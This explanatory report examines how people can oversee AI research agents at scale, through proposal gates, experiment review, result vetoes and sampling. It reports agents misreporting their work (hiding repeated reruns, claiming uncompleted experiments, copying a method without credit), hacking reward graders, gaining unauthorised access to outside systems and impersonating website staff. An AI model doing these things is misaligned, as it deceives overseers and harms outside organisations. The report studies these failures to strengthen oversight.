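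A person who read the instructions before the run might have noticed that they allowed forms, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Any list of forbidden actions will leave something out, so it is safer to control what the agent can reach. If the model had worked on saved copies of the pages, the police would have received nothing, however the instructions were worded. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

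Reviewers also need to test the actual set-up, because the description can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A reviewer who read only the plan would have thought the experiment was isolated. Trying to open an outside web page from the test environment would probably have exposed the mistake in seconds.

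### During the run

A reviewer who monitors a run's logs can stop the run when it goes wrong. That saves the remaining compute and may prevent harm that nobody foresaw. Monitoring logs is practical for one large training run lasting weeks, but much less so for hundreds of short experiments.

Kitano and colleagues found this out by using research agents themselves for six weeks, as they describe in a 2026 workshop paper at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. The deployment involved about 200 proposals and experiments, or around 33 a week, and monitoring the work live became overwhelming. The invented programme runs 1,000 experiments a week.

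The reviewer also has to tell infrastructure failures from failed ideas, because a crashed job and a bad idea can both show up as a missing or terrible score. Otherwise, the agent may drop a good idea because a machine ran out of memory.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda about keeping people involved in AI development, reports first-hand that researchers managing just a handful of agents are already failing to notice when the agents hack their rewards. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that watching agents work doesn't guarantee understanding what they are doing.

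Live monitoring is easier if the agent stops at certain points to ask a question, as the copper–zinc agents did, because a person then reads that question instead of a continuous log. This depends on the agent or the system recognising which moments matter, which an agent fails to do when it silently replaces a dataset to save time.

### After the run

Once a run has finished, the most useful check is to compare what happened with the plan. For the memory-compression project, the comparison might look like this:

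| | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memory used | 50% of the current system | 50% |
| Loss of accuracy | Under 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Test set | 10,000 questions | 2,000 questions |
| Random seeds | 5 | 8 run, 5 reported |
| Best published scheme | Tuned as long as the new ones | Default settings |

The top two rows would make a good abstract, but the other rows give three reasons to doubt it. A person can read the whole table in under a minute. Software should fill in the last column directly from the logs, because if the agent fills it in, the reviewer is again relying on the agent's summary.

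Some departures from a plan are improvements, so a mismatch shouldn't automatically count against a result. For example, the agent may have found that 8,000 of the questions were duplicates. The reviewer can use the table to see which mismatches to ask about.

Reviewing an experiment afterwards can't undo its effects on the outside world, and it catches problems only if people look at the right records. Anthropic found the first three of its four cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed and the company came across in August.

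Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. People couldn't have done this by hand, because reading the flagged transcripts alone, at a minute each, would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. The question of how far to trust an AI system with such a search applies to automated monitors in general.

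### What no single experiment shows

Suppose the agents working on cheaper inference run 400 experiments on memory compression. Each has a fair baseline, the right metric and an honest report, and many produce a small improvement. Someone reviewing each experiment would have no reason to object to any of them. But training a smaller model for the same job would have cut costs far more, and none of the agents tried it.

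The Dublin agent got stuck in much this way, with hypotheses that were mostly reasonable individually. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* warns that agents without quite the same taste and tacit knowledge as people will make slightly different decisions, and that these differences compound over many autonomous cycles. Each difference may be too small for a reviewer to challenge.

The problem in these cases is the experiments that nobody ran, which leave no logs. To find it, a person would have to look at the whole series, estimate how much the last 50 experiments added, and compare that with what the same compute might achieve elsewhere. That assessment is a job for whoever sets the brief or divides the compute.

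The effect of luck is also visible only across many experiments. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 experiments test ideas that really work. Each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an idea that works and a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement from one that doesn't. The week produces 80 real successes and 45 false ones, so 36% of the apparent successes are flukes. Since the code, data and reports behind the 45 could all be flawless, a reviewer would need to rerun the successful experiments, rather than reread them, to expose most of the flukes.

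### When to review every experiment

Reviewing an experiment makes financial sense if

chance of a fault × chance of catching it × loss from the fault > cost of the review.

In an invented example, a review takes ten minutes, costs $15 and catches 80% of faults. An ordinary experiment uses ten GPU-hours, worth $30, and has a 10% chance of a fault. Reviewing it in advance saves at most 0.1 × 0.8 × $30 = $2.40 of compute on average. The review pays for itself only if the average fault costs more than about $190, as it might if other experiments build on the result.

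An experiment with access to live websites might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, but the incident would cost $100,000 to put right. Reviewing the experiment is then worth 0.001 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $80, more than five times what the review costs. So reading every experiment can be justified in hazardous work even when faults are much rarer. The calculation also leaves out the effects on other people, who in the Philadelphia case could have included detectives and a grieving family, none of whom had agreed to take part in a test.

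For ordinary work, the case against reviewing every experiment is strong. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 experiments would take 167 hours a week, and the programme has 60 hours a week for everything. People who read that many routine experiments will also miss things when their attention lapses.

Waiting for approval also slows the research. Anthropic's automated researchers trained each method for about half an hour. If an agent like that had to wait an hour for approval before every run, it would complete about a third as many runs.

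A few ordinary experiments still deserve close reading because many other results depend on them. If all four directions use the same scoring script, for example, a bug in it could spoil a thousand results a week. Reading that script is a far better use of an afternoon than reading 20 experiments that rely on it.

Deciding which work counts as hazardous is harder. A list of dangerous topics would have missed the Philadelphia case, because carrying out example tasks on web pages sounds harmless. A better rule would be based on what a run can reach. A person might review in advance every run with access to the internet, private data, laboratory equipment, or the systems that score and monitor the agents. If 40 experiments a week qualified, reading each for half an hour would take 20 hours. The other 960 could go ahead without individual approval, as long as somebody has tested that they can't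 reach any of those things.

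## What does a veto after the results catch and miss?

The agents in the invented programme finish the memory-compression project and report that one scheme halves memory use and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. This is one of 50 results they report that week. Most of the experiments behind those results ran without individual approval, so the person reviewing them may be seeing the work for the first time. The reviewer no longer has to guess whether the scheme will work, but still has to decide what the company should do with it.

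### Five decisions

People can believe a result, publish it, build on it, scale it up or deploy it. A veto can cover any of these:

| Decision | Question for the memory-compression result | What a refusal can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | Does the scheme really cost only 0.3 points? | Acting on a false claim |
| Publish | Would outsiders benefit, and could anyone misuse it? | Errors or hazards spreading outside the company |
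| Build on | Is it sound enough to be the starting point for other projects? | One error spreading through later work |
| Scale up | Is it worth testing on a model 100 times larger? | A large compute bill |
| Deploy | Will it work on customers' documents, which may differ from the test set? | Harm to users |

A reviewer can approve a result for some uses and reject it for others, because a mistake does more harm in some uses than in others. Suppose a reviewer thinks the compression result is 60% likely to hold up. A follow-up project would save 300 GPU-hours if it does and waste 200 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 200 = 100 GPU-hours. Deploying the scheme would save $100,000 if it works and lose $400,000 in business if it fails, for an average loss of $100,000. The company should build on the result now, but deploy it only once the reviewer's confidence exceeds 80%.

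A veto on publication can also be unrelated to doubts about the result. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such veto. With the organisers' consent, the team sent three papers written by The AI Scientist to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short.

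The organisers said that they would very likely have accepted the successful paper, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it. They had decided before the review to withdraw all three papers whatever the scores, to avoid setting a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed how to disclose and evaluate it. Because they decided early, nobody had to weigh this principle against an acceptance they had already received. The veto only kept the paper out of the workshop, and Lu and colleagues later printed it in full in the supplement to their article in *Nature*.

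### Evidence instead of forecasts

People who read proposals are poor at predicting which ideas will succeed. When they decide on a veto after the results, they can see what the agents did, and a project that seemed promising can become an obvious one to reject.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took one research question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a shift in the data given to a model that analyses tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. The two papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for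 a conference.

They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the tables paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject), on several grounds:

- Data: the agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked examples and barely justified the choice.
- Reasoning: in the tables paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap".
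- Originality: the work added little to earlier research, although the personas paper did better here.
- Writing: the prose was so dense and so heavily hedged that the reviewers struggled to tell what the agents had found.

A reviewer at a project gate would probably have approved both projects. The authors thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. Both projects went wrong later, when the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within about half a day because of small, weak tests, and never fundamentally changed course again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

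A search for cheating would not have caught the problem either. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. The papers were mostly honest accounts of weak research. Rejecting them required judging what counts as a good answer to the question.

Rejecting drafts did little to improve the work. During the tables project, AI reviewers sent the agent's drafts back ten times, and the agent responded mainly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. A person who rejects a result may therefore also need to give an instruction, such as to start again with real data. Otherwise, the agent could resubmit the same project in more cautious wording.

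People can also reject a paper but keep some of what it found. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly. The personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect, which the authors considered potentially interesting. The company in the invented programme could refuse to publish a paper like this and still properly test one of its findings.

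Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. They had also answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. However, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of the failures in a rerun of the tables question. Better models than both are now available, so the study is better evidence about what a veto can catch than about how often current agents fail.

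### What the report leaves out

Evidence helps people less if the agents choose which evidence people see. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports this problem in InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can discover a new training method as good as one people recently invented.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

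On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both agents had repeated near-identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements, while Sol left its reruns out entirely. Both agents also described their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and hardly acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Few of the statements were false, and a reviewer who read only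 the write-ups could easily have accepted both results. The researchers ended up checking each result themselves.

This is one task with one human method for comparison. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested more agents on more subjects. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set out in advance what a good one would have to show. Nine agents attempted all 15. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check of whether the paper was an honest account of the work. The commonest faults were:

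- the paper didn't match its own code (90 papers)
- its numbers contradicted the recorded evidence (85)
- it claimed work that the agent had never completed (68)

Some of these faults are careless rather than deceptive. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the schedule instead of the plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. A person who saw that line in a report would have had no reason to ask about the missing four.

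The total of 114 depends on how strict the check is and on which AI system does the grading. A single failed item failed a paper, and requiring 90% of the items instead raises the number of passes from 21 to 31. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a model from a different company, and twice as many passed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. In the memory-compression report, for example, the 0.3 points might be a real measurement from short documents that the agent presented as the result for long ones.

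A reviewer who searches the files for "0.3" would find it and be reassured, but in the study that kind of search accepted 87–95% of the misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tests whether the surrounding text points to the right run. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. It certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were also correct, so a reviewer could use it to decide which numbers to ask about, but not which to reject.

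Access to the files makes faults easier to find, as it does with single experiments. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures from Luo and colleagues in which such access raised audit accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5%.

### Counting the failed attempts

A report with accurate numbers can still mislead if it leaves out how many attempts the agents made. Suppose the agents test 20 variations of a compression scheme, none of which is better than the current system, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement. The chance that all 20 tests correctly show no improvement is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false success is about 64%.

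| Useless variations tested | Chance of at least one apparent success | Average number of apparent successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

The winning variation's code, data and statistics could all be correct, and its report would look the same whether the agents had tried one variation or 100. The reviewer needs to know the number of attempts to judge how much weight to give the result.

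These figures assume that each variation's luck is independent. Near-identical variations tested on the same questions tend to get lucky together, so the true chance for 20 of them is between 5% and 64%.

A reviewer who knows the number of attempts could demand stronger evidence. Dividing the 5% threshold by the 20 attempts gives 0.25% per test, which brings the chance of any false success back down to about 5%. But the stricter threshold also misses more real improvements: a test that would normally detect one 80% of the time would now do so only about 40% of the time.

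Rerunning the apparent successes on fresh data usually works better. A useless variation has a 0.25% chance of passing twice, so the protection is the same, but a real improvement has a 64% chance. With 20 useless variations, this takes one extra run on average. If the agents can repeat the rerun until it succeeds, the problem returns.

Agents can hide the number of attempts without lying. If 20 agents each test one variation and only the one with a lucky result files a report, that agent can truthfully report one attempt. The company therefore has to count attempts at a question across the whole programme. It could get the count from its compute records, which include every run, reported or not.

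Conference acceptance has the same weakness. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Luck also plays a large part in which papers get in. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

Lu and colleagues reported submitting three papers, one of which was accepted. That is below the workshop's average acceptance rate of 70%. People had also chosen the three papers from a larger batch, selecting the most promising outputs at each stage. The experiment showed that The AI Scientist could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but it provides much less evidence about how often it would.

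### What a veto can't undo

By the time anyone can reject the memory-compression result, the project has already used its 250 GPU-hours. The reviewer should ignore this when deciding, since rejecting the result won't recover them, but people may find that difficult after a project that used a lot of compute. If a fault was already visible in the proposal, waiting to veto the result wastes that compute.

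A veto after the results also can't undo effects outside the company. In October 2026, agents in an outside organisation's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Rejecting the evaluation's results would not have reversed any of that.

Knowledge is harder still to take back. Suppose the alignment agents discover a prompt that defeats all of the company's safeguards. Refusing to publish keeps the prompt from outsiders for a while, but the staff have read it and the agents' logs contain it. The company can delete the logs but can't make the staff forget, and agents that found the prompt once could probably find it again.

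A veto on using a result in later work has a similar gap, because agents read past work when they propose new projects. They can still borrow from a rejected result if the company leaves it in the log with a note explaining the rejection, but they may waste compute rediscovering it if the company deletes it. The note is usually the better choice for a result that is merely wrong, while dangerous results are better deleted.

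Reviewers can miss an idea that an agent has borrowed without saying so. Epoch AI also ran InnovationEval on GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra achieved the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO. Nobody had forbidden Astra to use the method, so it wasn't defying a veto. Still, the result suggests that agents could reintroduce a rejected idea without labelling it, and a reviewer who looked only for the idea's name would miss it.

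Delay makes these problems worse. If the agents can use a result as soon as they report it, and five projects a week adopt the new compression scheme, a veto after four weeks leaves 20 projects to recheck. The company could hold each result back until somebody decides whether to veto it, but that slows the research. It could instead record which projects depend on each result, so that people can at least find the 20. Holding results back makes more sense for work that many projects will use at once, such as a shared scoring script.

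### When a computer can check the result

In some fields, a computer can confirm a finished result almost completely. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

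Mathematicians and programmers certified the proof the next day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they give four reasons for their confidence:

1. Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
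3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A mathematician had to judge only the statement of the hypothesis, which is tiny compared with the 17-million-line proof. Nobody had to read the proof to know that it is correct.

The number of attempts doesn't affect the proof's validity either, because Lean would have rejected any bad arguments Claude tried first. A false proof could get through mainly because of a bug in the checker, which an AI system making millions of attempts might stumble on. Using several independent checkers guards against this, because one bug is unlikely to affect them all.

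A proof written in ordinary prose still needs readers to check it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a 940-page, human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo also appeared on 20 November. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

People can now believe the Riemann hypothesis without understanding why it is true. Torres points out that the checks don't explain the proof, and Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that much at a page a minute would take over two years of full-time work. Mathematicians can use the theorem immediately, but somebody has to extract the ideas behind it before anyone can build on them.

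Most of the invented programme's results can be only partly checked this way. A computer can confirm that the compression scheme uses half the memory and rerun the accuracy test, but it can't prove that the test resembles what customers will do with the product. The company could save people's attention by having software confirm the measurable parts, so that people only judge whether the measurements support the claim.

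A proof checker also can't show whether a question deserved the effort. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so nobody needed to ask whether it was worth pursuing. But Lean would also accept a valid proof of a theorem that interests no one. In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* article that Torres summarises. Even if a computer had confirmed every result, people would still have to decide which ones were worth a mathematician's time and whether to use the next month's compute to produce more.

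## How much human attention does each level need as output grows?

The people running the invented programme have 60 hours a week for oversight. Suppose they read everything the agents produce. A proposal takes 30 minutes to review, and a finished result takes two hours. An experiment takes 15 minutes because the reviewer looks at the logs as well as the code.

| Control point | Items a week | Hours to read them all | Coverage if all 60 hours went here | Coverage at ten times the output |
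|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project gate | 40 proposals | 20 | 100%, with 40 hours to spare | 30% |
| Experiment review | 1,000 experiments | 250 | 24% | 2.4% |
| Result veto | 50 results | 100 | 60% | 6% |
| All three | | 370 | 16% of the hours needed | 1.6% of the hours needed |

Coverage is the share of the agents' output that a human examines. Full coverage at all three levels would take 370 hours a week, the work of about nine full-time people. At ten times the output, it would take 3,700 hours a week and more than 90 people. If a reviewer's hour costs $90 and a GPU-hour costs $3, reviewing a week's work at the current output would cost $33,300, slightly more than the $30,000 of compute that produced it.

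The project gate takes by far the least human time of the three because each proposal covers about 25 experiments, though reading every proposal doesn't make people any better at predicting which ones will succeed. That time may also stay low for longer. If agents ran ten times as many experiments within each project, the gate would still take 20 hours a week, but each approval would cover 250 experiments and the reader would know less about what they had approved.

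### Rewards and budgets take the same hours but carry more risk

The table omits the reward and the compute allocation because the work they need depends on the number of graders, briefs and directions. The programme has four directions whether it runs 1,000 experiments a week or 10,000. If maintaining the graders and briefs takes six hours a week and dividing the compute takes two, the total of eight hours could stay about the same as output grows.

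A mistake at either level becomes more expensive, though. Suppose the grader for cheaper inference has a flaw that nobody notices for four weeks. At 250 experiments a week, the flaw misdirects 1,000 experiments and wastes $30,000 of compute. At ten times the output, it misdirects 10,000 and wastes $300,000.

It therefore makes sense to test graders more carefully as output grows, but the extra time needed may be modest. Say a new grader has a 20% chance of a flaw like this one, and every four hours of testing halves that chance. The expected cost of testing for h hours is

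$90 × h + $30,000 × 0.2 × 2^(−h/4).

This is lowest at about 14 hours of testing. With $300,000 at stake, it is lowest at about 27 hours, so the company would test for roughly twice as long, and the remaining chance of a flaw would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%.

The assumption that testing keeps halving the risk is optimistic. None of the human researchers working with Anthropic's first automated alignment researchers predicted any of the four ways these agents hacked the reward, and more time thinking about the grader in advance might not have helped much. Some of that time would be better spent looking at what the agents did with the grader once they had it.

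Budgets are easier to correct, since people can change next week's shares of compute if this week's were wrong. But each planning round covers more work when agents are faster. If the agents do ten weeks' worth of research in one week, a weekly meeting about compute covers as much research as a meeting every ten weeks did before.

### What partial coverage catches

Since the company can't read everything, it could read a random sample. If people spent all 60 hours on experiments, they could review 240 of the 1,000. Suppose reviewers spot the fault in 70% of the faulty experiments they read. If just one experiment that week has a serious fault, the chance of catching it is 0.24 × 0.7, or about 17%. At ten times the output, the same 240 reviews cover 2.4% of the experiments, and the chance drops below 2%.

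Faults that appear in many experiments are much easier to catch. If c is coverage, d is the chance of spotting a fault in an experiment that somebody reads, and k is the number of experiments with the fault, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − c × d)^k.

This formula assumes that each review is an independent chance to spot the fault. The right-hand column of the next table takes the opposite extreme, in which there is a 70% chance that reviewers can recognise this kind of fault wherever it appears and a 30% chance that they can't recognise it anywhere.

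| Where the fault appears | Chance of catching it, independent reviews | Chance of catching it, all-or-nothing recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 experiment in 1,000 | 17% | 17% |
| 1 experiment in 10,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 20 experiments in 1,000 | 97% | 70% |
| 20 experiments in 10,000 | 29% | 27% |
| 200 experiments in 10,000 | 97% | 69% |

If output grows tenfold and the number of experiments with the fault grows with it, from 20 to 200, a sample of the same size covers a tenth of the share it did before but still contains about five faulty experiments. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. If reviews are independent, reading 240 experiments a week gives a 95% chance of catching any fault that affects about 1.8% of experiments, whatever the total output.

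As output grows, a fixed number of random reviews will still find systematic faults, such as a bug in a scoring script that every direction uses, but will miss rare ones. A fault that affected one experiment a week would go unnoticed for about six weeks on average at present, and for more than a year at ten times the output.

The independence assumption matters most for the systematic faults. A reviewer who misses a subtle data leak in the first experiment may well miss it in the fifth, and under all-or-nothing recognition, sampling more experiments cannot raise the chance of catching it above 70%. Extra hours from the same reviewers would then achieve almost nothing, but someone with different expertise might help a lot in a few hours. Real cases presumably fall between the two columns.

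The sample of experiments people read also has to be random. People will be tempted to read only those with the most exciting results, which is a good way to find exaggerated successes but misses bugs that made good ideas look like failures.

Missing rare faults may be acceptable in ordinary experiments, since a single faulty run in the invented programme wastes $30 of compute unless other work builds on it. Rare faults are more serious in hazardous experiments, so sampling is the wrong way to check those. Reading every run with access to the internet or other sensitive systems takes 20 hours a week now and would take 200 at ten times the output. Even this narrow rule would eventually require more time than reviewers have, and the company would then have to reduce the number of runs with that kind of access.

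### How fast is output growing?

Tenfold growth could arrive soon. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. The share of researchers running 8 to 16 agents at once also rose, from 1.4% in May to 24.1% in October, according to OpenAI's November report.

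Someone who spends an entire eight-hour day running 12 agents has 40 minutes for each. That slightly overstates the problem if the November figures, like OpenAI's September ones, are daily peaks that include subagents (agents that another agent starts). Twelve agents may be working on only two or three tasks.

Running this many agents is still unusual elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that just over 10% of OpenAI Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

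Spending has grown even faster than the number of agents. In August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, estimates the recent growth rate. If the invented programme's experiments also doubled every month, they would grow tenfold in about 14 weeks, and coverage would fall from 24% to 2.4%.

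The work that needs reviewing probably grows more slowly than this, because agents can spend more on each task without producing more results. OpenAI does report that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but it also had far more compute than in 2025.

Anthropic's figures show how much human attention even the exceptions can take. Yang Chen, in *Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work* (2026), a Chinese-language article for the news site Wallstreetcn, reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once inside the company in August. Agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and automated monitoring blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Spending five minutes on each blocked decision would take nearly 1,800 hours, a month's work for 11 people. Many of those blocks may not need a person's attention. Yang also points out that the blocking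 rate isn't an error rate, so it doesn't show how many decisions a person should have reviewed.

#### Fewer rescues, more to check

Agents also need less help than they did. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, and by October they completed 46%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. (The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need.)

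This saves attention on each task, but not necessarily in total. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that failed or needed a person fell from 77% to 54%. If researchers delegated more than about 1.4 times as many of these tasks in October, the number that failed or needed a person still rose. A task that an agent finishes alone may also need checking, which can take longer because nobody watched the work.

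Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between oversight demand, which is how much oversight the research needs, and the oversight that people achieve. Faster agents raise demand by producing more code, experiments and decisions per hour, and they may also raise the stakes of each decision. But agents that take over routine coding free up researchers' time, and they leave fuller records than people do, which makes their work easier to audit. Whether the gap grows depends partly on how a company uses the time it saves. Chan and colleagues note that it could use that time for more research, which would add to the demand.

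#### One team's records

The most detailed record of how people divide their attention comes from a team that used agents to build a Chinese AI model for research and engineering. *Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses how the team used the agents, based on 769 task records from 56 people and the agents' logs.

The researchers followed 22 of these people from 7 August to 4 September and counted the actions agents took per human prompt. The median rose from 11.0 to 28.5. The spread between people also widened, with some delegating far more than others.

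People still made most of the choices:

| Type of decision | A person made the final choice |
|---|---|
| Goals or scope | 93.4% |
| Methods or parameters | 85.5% |
| Acceptance criteria | 81.9% |

In 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters, an agent proposed an option and a person selected it. Agents proposed options much less often when the decision was about goals or scope.

In 76.0% of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, people stepped in to move the work forward, and agents recovered on their own in 23.0%. People mostly helped by giving information. They supplied context or clarified what they wanted in 35.2% of cases, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They took over the work in only 0.7%. A few minutes of a person's attention could evidently set off a lot of agent work, which is an efficient way to steer if the person understands the problem.

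The figures don't show how often that was so. Participants themselves judged who had made each decision, and someone who accepts an agent's proposal after reading one line counts as having made the final choice, just like someone who spends an afternoon on the alternatives. Actions per prompt is also a crude measure, because reading a file and launching a training run may each count as one action. Still, people at this company kept nearly all the decisions about goals while each instruction set off about 2.6 times as much agent activity as it had a month before. *Atria Dawn* acknowledges that each choice now involves more agent work than anyone could check carefully.

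#### A conference fills up

Academic conferences are also running into the limits of human attention as people use AI to write more papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

STOC's 2027 programme committee has 99 members and almost 17 papers per member. With 800 papers, it would have had eight per member. If three members read each paper, the load would rise from 24 papers each to 50. Several other conferences have also grown quickly, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. ICLR, the machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

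Submissions to STOC doubled in a year despite new rules meant to limit them, while the working hours of STOC's committee presumably didn't double. The committee blames AI tools for making it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. It doesn't estimate how much of the growth this explains, and fields also grow for other reasons.

### Attention gets weaker with use

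The coverage calculations treat a reviewer's sixtieth hour as being as good as the first. Research on people who monitor machines suggests otherwise.

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

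Reading code is very different from looking at pictures, so these exact rates won't carry over, but a reviewer who opens one sound experiment after another is in a similar situation. Suppose better agents cut the share of faulty experiments in the invented programme from 10% to 1%, and reviewers who read everything missed faults at the rates in that study. They would miss 16 faults a week before the improvement and three afterwards. The programme would be better off overall, but each remaining fault would be nearly twice as likely to get through.

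People also monitor a machine less closely when it is usually right. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that this complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. A researcher running a dozen agents is in much the same position as the people in those studies, who had to monitor an automated system while doing something else.

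Approving requests one at a time causes its own kind of fatigue. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and described users who stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The approval rate doesn't show whether people refused the harmful requests, which is the important question. If 99% of the requests were harmless, people who approved 93% would be refusing too many. The rate does show that most of the time people spent on these prompts changed nothing, which is a poor use of 60 hours a week.

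#### Does a better display help?

If the records are too long, a clearer display might let people check more of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants.

In the first study, people used the agent's existing display, which listed each step with summaries and screenshots. They could change the plan or try again. People and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting recipes, and 10 of 12 at comparing the price of an annual aquarium pass with day tickets. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log showed three items added to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained two.

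Participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work, but found it hard to catch up when they came back. The summaries were long and repetitive. One person said it was hard to go back after missing a key moment.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart of the agent's process did worst, and participants liked it least. The most successful design set out what the task required. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and a display that emphasised the process encouraged this mistake.

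The researchers then built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

These estimates are very rough because there were so few participants, and checking aquarium ticket prices isn't much like checking a training run. The result is still worrying, because a company could easily mistake faster, more confident reviewers for better ones.

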